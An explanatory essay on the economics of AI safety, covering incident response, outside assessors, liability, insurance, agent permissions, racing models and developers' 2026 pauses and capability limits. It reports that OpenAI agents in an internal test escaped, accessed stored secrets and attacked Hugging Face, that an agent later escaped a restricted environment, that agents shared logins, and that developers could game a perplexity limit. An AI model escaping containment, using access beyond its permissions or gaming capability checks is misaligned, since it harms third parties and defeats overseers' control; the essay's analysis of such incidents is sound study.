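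The decision on June 27 resembles the near misses that Dillon and Tinsley studied. The agents had misbehaved but apparently done no serious harm, so the test continued. OpenAI did respond more strongly on July 5, but it mostly repaired one piece of software, when the larger danger was that the agents would keep looking for a way out. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time, although an internal team had seen some of them in May. Information failed to reach the top, as it did at Nokia, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have suppressed it.

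These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but its staff may have investigated many similar alerts that proved to be false alarms. An investigator judging the June 27 decision would need to know how many such alerts OpenAI received that month and what it would have lost by stopping the test.

The incident looks more like OpenAI misjudging what it stood to lose than a case of weak incentives. The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed releasing one called Astra. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states told it to preserve documents. Stopping one test for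 a few days would almost certainly have cost less, though competitive pressure to release models may have made a pause look expensive.

Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot". Dillon's research suggests that developers will become more careful if they see it that way, but may relax if they see it as a disaster that their engineers contained.

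### Outside assessors

After the incident, METR urged AI companies to log such cases and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder. Some developers have since given outsiders more access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. In November OpenAI announced agreements that let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company as assessors, within an agreed scope, and publish their findings independently.

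Outside assessors can correct a developer's misjudgment because they have less reason to believe its tests are under control. Outside analysts played a similar role for Nokia's board in 2012. Published findings can also strengthen a developer's weak incentive to invest in safety, since customers and courts can learn about dangers the developer would have preferred to keep private.

The August investigation shows how limited such access can be. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on one week of events. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. The transcripts were so numerous and long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

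Wijk and colleagues also say that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their choices in drafting and editing the report. They stand by their conclusions, but an assessor who needs the developer's permission to return has a reason to be tactful. Part of this problem remains under the newer agreements, because OpenAI can still redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Barkett and colleagues prefer the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes independently of both airlines and the aviation regulator.

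### Liability, insurance and regulation

Liability makes a firm pay for more of the harm it causes. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If such suits succeed, developers will expect to bear more of these costs.

Liability works less well for very large accidents because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. If the firm in the opening example is liable for 40 but owns only 30, the safeguard is worth 4.5 to it instead of 6, so it again declines to pay 5. Liability can also discourage openness, because a developer that investigates a near miss thoroughly creates documents that a plaintiff can use. This is partly why Congress protected companies that shared information about the Year 2000 problem.

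Insurance can make a safeguard's value visible every year, even when no accident happens. Suppose a firm would be liable for 40 if an accident happened, and a safeguard costing 5 cuts the chance of one from 20 percent to 5 percent. The firm's expected loss falls from 8 to 2. An insurer that can check the safeguard could cut the premium by 6, so the firm would have a reason to buy it. If the insurer cannot check, it must charge the same premium either way. An insured firm would gain nothing from the safeguard, so insurance could make it less careful.

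Economists call this problem moral hazard. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed test of AI insurance so far, simulated 300 firms for 300 days, using a language model to make each firm's decisions. With insurance available, 84 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end, compared with 75 percent without it, and fewer went bankrupt. The simulation held moral hazard constant, so it cannot show whether insurance makes firms safer. If the accident rate per adopting firm stayed the same, the additional adopters would raise the number of accidents by about an eighth.

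A regulator can require a safeguard directly, which works even if managers misjudge the risk. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, so a precaution that lowered the chance of that fine by 5 percentage points would be worth €30 million, in addition to the harm prevented.

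It is unclear how much these powers cover. OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing, and The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to such tests. Regulators may also depend on the companies they supervise for expertise. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. When regulators depend on a developer this way, a rule can give people false confidence in tests the developer designed for itself.

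### When safety spending is wasted

Spending more on safety does not always make a system safer. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes software that healthcare providers used to decide which patients needed extra help. The software's developers explicitly worried about bias, but they used the cost of patients' past care to measure how sick those patients were, and did not see that this hid the bias. Spending money to check the software's predictions against those costs would not have revealed the problem.

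A firm can also spend too much on safety. A safeguard that costs 20 and prevents an expected loss of 15 is a bad investment for society, however terrible the accident would be. Firms may still buy such safeguards if their own loss would be larger than the harm to everyone else. Bard's wrong answer about a telescope, for example, cost Google's shareholders far more than it cost anyone else. After such a loss, a company might spend heavily on preventing embarrassment but too little on preventing harm that outsiders would never trace to it.

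Extra monitoring alone might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because OpenAI's monitoring tool had already raised an alarm on June 27. Stopping the test after any escape until someone outside the team had explained it might have helped more, and such a rule would need few more staff. But pauses also cost money. Suppose each pause costs the firm 1, and one alert in 20 would otherwise lead to an accident that costs the firm 40 and society 100. Pausing for all 20 alerts costs 20 and saves the firm 40, so the firm should adopt the rule for its own sake. If only one alert in 50 is serious, pausing for all 50 costs 50 and still saves the firm only 40, so the firm will adopt the rule only if someone makes it bear more of the harm to others.

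## How fast firms deploy AI agents and release new models

Deployment pacing covers how soon a firm uses or releases an AI system and how soon it lets the system act without human approval. A firm can be slow to adopt AI agents and still give the few it uses too much freedom. An insurer might use agents in only one of its twenty departments but let them pay claims of up to 5,000 without approval before measuring how often they make mistakes. It would forgo savings in nineteen departments and take an unknown risk in the other.

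The habits that slow adoption do not necessarily make a firm careful about permissions. If a supervisor checks payments at the end of each day, a clerk who makes 50 payments a day can repeat a mistake at most 50 times before anyone notices, while an agent that makes 5,000 can repeat it up to 5,000 times. Fear can also make a firm too restrictive or too permissive. A manager afraid of blame may refuse to let an agent act at all. One afraid of looking slow may exaggerate a trial's success, and senior managers who believe the report may then widen the agent's permissions.

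### What agents may do without approval

The sharpest recent change appears in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), which reports surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat of people whose organizations use autonomous agents. In July, 75 percent said their organization already let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or was preparing to allow this within a year. By August, that share had fallen to 56 percent, and the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20 to 42 percent.

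These figures are weak evidence that companies changed their minds within a month. The July and August respondents were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Reported use of OpenAI's testing tools also rose from 31 to 59 percent between the two surveys, a change that would be hard to believe within the same companies. More of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases, but that does not explain the fall, because the share fell further among people with that authority, from 88 to 61 percent. The headline figures count plans as well as existing permissions, so companies may have dropped plans without withdrawing any freedom their agents already had.

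If the fall is real, one possible cause is the attack on Hugging Face, which became public in July. Plumb notes that the data do not establish any cause.

Other surveys found that firms give agents less freedom. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that, among the firms surveyed, all wholesalers, 90 percent of retailers and 85 percent of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. Gadgets Magazine's *Executives like AI's productivity boost, but few trust it to act* (2026) reports that 10 percent of enterprises surveyed by TCS, an Indian IT services company, let agents carry out decisions without human approval.

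| Survey | Who answered | What the firm allows | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 140 readers and panel members | Some low-risk changes to live systems without human review | 27% (32% of those that use autonomous agents) |
| TCS, published by November 2026 | 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries | Agents carrying out decisions without human approval | 10% |
| PYMNTS, May 2026 | 60 technology executives at US firms with revenue of at least $1 billion | Fully autonomous action | None |

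The results are compatible. A company that lets an agent correct a web page after automated tests, but requires approval for every payment, belongs in VentureBeat's 27 percent and might truthfully tell TCS that its agents need approval. The respondents also differ, since people who read a technology news site probably work at companies more willing to take risks than the average wholesaler. The PYMNTS percentages are consistent with a sample of 20 firms in each industry. If that was the sample size, the 5 percent of retailers that let agents act with human approval was one firm.

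A firm may also have less control over its agents than its written limits suggest. An article Plumb links to reports that at 22 of 37 companies that enforced permissions for agents, some agents still shared login credentials. An agent using another's login can do whatever the login's owner is allowed to do.

### Inertia or a sound reading of reliability

Whether a firm should require approval depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose having an employee review an agent's action costs 2 and catches 80 percent of mistakes. If a mistake costs 500, review prevents an average loss per action of 400 times the error rate, so it is worth paying for when the agent gets more than 0.5 percent of its actions wrong. The threshold is 5 percent if a mistake costs 50, as with a small refund, and 0.005 percent if it costs 50,000.

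A firm also needs enough experience to know its agents' error rate. To be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.5 percent, it needs roughly 600 consecutive actions without a mistake. For 0.005 percent, it needs about 60,000. A firm that still requires human approval for actions where a mistake would be expensive may therefore be reading the evidence correctly, even if its agents have never made such a mistake.

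In the VentureBeat survey, 61 percent of respondents whose organizations test AI systems before deployment reported that, within the previous year, an agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. One failure a year is too little evidence to estimate the error rate at a company that runs hundreds of tests, and a human reviewer might have missed the same fault. But the survey results do show that passing an automated test is not enough to justify removing human review where mistakes are expensive.

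The uniform limits in the PYMNTS survey look more like inertia. Wholesale firms used AI for 35 of the survey's 75 tasks, and mistakes in some of those 35 must do little harm and be easy to reverse, yet none of the firms let an agent act on any of them. A firm that had assessed its agents' reliability would probably treat refunds differently from large payments. But some firms may have simple rules because complicated ones are hard to enforce, and others because they fear being sued.

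Firms that only let agents look things up also learn less about how well agents act. They could have an agent prepare each action and an employee approve it, and record how often the employee corrects the agent. If corrections stay below the threshold for thousands of actions, continuing to review every one wastes money. A firm that stops reviewing without such a record can only guess whether corrections would stay below the threshold. The surveys don't show how many firms keep this record.

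### Why developers have a reason to hurry

Competition between AI developers can make each one release its models sooner than it would like. Suppose two developers, A and B, have finished similar models, and each can either test its model for three months or release it at once. Each cell shows A's profit, then B's.

| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A releases at once | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

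If B tests, A earns 12 by releasing at once and 10 by testing. If B releases at once, A earns 6 by doing the same and 4 by testing. A therefore earns more by releasing at once whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release at once and earn 6 each, though they would have earned 10 each if both had tested. A better forecast would not help, because neither developer has misjudged its own interest.

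AI developers have little reason to delay a new model to protect the old one's sales (the replacement effect) once a rival's model would take those sales anyway, as Google found when ChatGPT appeared. Kodak, by contrast, gained another year of film profits for each year it delayed digital photography in the 1980s.

Testing becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, if a developer that skips it expects to lose more than 2 from accidents, lawsuits or a damaged reputation. The same is true if testing attracts customers or staff worth more than 2. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the appeal to staff to influence other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the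 practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The claim is plausible, but Amodei heads a company that benefits from it.

Developers also face this choice repeatedly, because they release new models every few months or even weeks. Suppose each developer keeps testing only until the other skips testing. A developer that skips testing then gains 2 today but loses 4 on every later release. Both can therefore keep testing without a contract, as long as they can see what the other is doing and expect many more releases. This arrangement breaks down if one of them believes that the next model will settle the competition.

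### A model of a race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) analyzes a race of that kind. It assumes that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each of n teams has a capability c, equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

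A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds risk, at an average cost of ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

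s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

Teams choose complete safety if μ is larger than e × n. Otherwise, they take more risk when there are more teams, when they dislike one another more, and when capability matters less relative to skipping safety precautions. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
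|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that does not know it is behind has no special reason to take risks to catch up. When every team's capability is public, the leader is less careful the smaller its lead, so a close race is more dangerous. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one that is only 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3.

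The percentages are not forecasts for the AI industry. The model assumes a single winner, but several competing AI developers earn money, and none has won permanently. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although customers pay for reliable products. It includes only the teams, so it doesn't measure harm to others. The model is more useful for showing what makes a race dangerous, though some of those results change with its assumptions. For example, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because the winner is then more likely to be a very capable team that has no need to cut corners.

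### Developers that delayed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because of a leap in its ability to hack. The organizations were to use it to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI and METR had tested the model before its release, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

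A developer in the two-firm example would have released the model to everyone in April. Anthropic may have been able to wait because it was ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of the trend, though it found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. A delay of about two months does a developer little harm if rivals need much longer to catch up. Anthropic could also let some customers use the model while it prepared safeguards for the rest, an option the two-firm example leaves out.

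The general release in June may have happened because the safeguards were ready, or because Anthropic expected a competitor to release something similar. Internal documents could distinguish these explanations if they show whether the planned date moved when a safeguard failed a test or when a rival announced a model.

OpenAI also slowed down in 2026, after its own agents had caused trouble. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reported in August that the company was slowing the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) attributes a pause in parts of this work to the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI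 says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a restricted environment. The incidents had made it more damaging for OpenAI to continue, and the two-firm example favors caution under that condition.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Reports differ about what he had paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a delay in training. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) specifies that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November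 to January. Delaying training postpones a future release but takes nothing off the market, so it costs less at first than withholding a finished model.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors who expected the delay to lose the company a lot of money should have sold. Buyers may have taken the delay as a sign of a comfortable lead, or expected it to prevent expensive accidents. But rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and they may also have moved the price. One morning's trading is weak evidence that caution is profitable, but it does count against the idea that a developer always loses investors' support when it delays a release.

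Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, mostly from the teams that build its models. Reassigning them is a stronger sign of commitment than the announcement, because they would otherwise have been improving the company's products.

### Agreed limits on capability

Two developers that would both prefer to test have a reason to agree to do so. Many employees of AI developers also want an agreement. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that these employees had asked the American government to help build a plan for slowing down. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so companies cannot simply arrange this among themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally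 challenging, and will require government support".

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one-half lowers the perplexity to 2.

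Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He also published the company's figures, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. In the racing model, publication can help or harm when developers already know their own capability. With two teams and μ = 1, publication lowers the chance of disaster from 56 to 42 percent at e = 0.5 and makes no difference at e = 1. If capability matters more (μ = 2), publication raises the chance from 33 to 42 percent at e = 1. The model omits the main benefit of publication, which is that the figures can help developers check whether everyone is keeping to an agreement.

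Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from rewards for completing tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concerns that a limit would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment difficulties, and that developers could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

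There is good evidence that perplexity fails to capture much of a model's capability. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones. If that carries over to the leading developers, progress that would have taken 12 months would take about 23 under a limit, though the estimate could be anywhere from 16 to 34 months. Developers that could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on the later stages.

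Developers could also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite even if it were extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favor the proposal, because an imperfect standard would gain time and developers could amend it later.

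Enforcement is a harder problem. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the two-firm example, a developer that breaks an agreement to test still earns 12 instead of 10. If inspectors would catch the breach half the time, the penalty must be more than 4 to deter it. Amodei suggests giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, which would improve the chance of detection but would not supply the penalty. A developer that never joined the agreement could also take customers from those that kept it.

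An agreement may also suit some developers better than others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. A common limit can preserve a leader's advantage. That may be part of Amodei's motive, but it cannot explain why OpenAI proposed limits when, in Karpf's view, it was losing. The two-firm example can explain both proposals, since each developer would earn more under an agreement that the other kept.

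### What a slower release costs

Delaying a model's release postpones its benefits as well as its dangers. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a new model would bring benefits worth 1 billion a month, three more months of testing cost 3 billion. The extra testing is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a 100 billion accident from 5 percent to 1 percent, which reduces the expected loss by 4 billion, but not if it cuts the chance only to 3 percent, which reduces it by 2 billion.

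In computer security, a delay can also leave defenders without the best tools. OpenAI cites Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a period in which advanced AI can help defenders before similar models become widely available. Anthropic's restricted release in April made use of such a period, but it helped only the organizations that received the model. A small hospital or software company outside the program had to wait, while attackers could use any model they could find.

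Developers also learn from real use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that laboratory experiments and theory cannot reveal every problem. VentureBeat's figures on failures after testing support this, but OpenAI has a financial interest in the argument because it earns money by releasing models. A developer can get some of the same information from a small group of customers before it sells a model to everyone.

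Developers may also keep discovering better training methods during a delay without using them. A company that breaks the limit, or a thief who steals the methods, could then advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues recommend limiting research on training methods too. They think a delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterward does more harm than the extra time did good.

Slower releases don't address the risks from models that a developer is already using internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were part of an internal test. Anthropic has therefore said it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, and this period could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Amodei has suggested that lawmakers require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days is enough to run many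 automated tests but leaves little time to repair a serious fault, so the value of the wait depends on whether Anthropic would extend it after a bad result. Anthropic has said it may extend its six-week training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.
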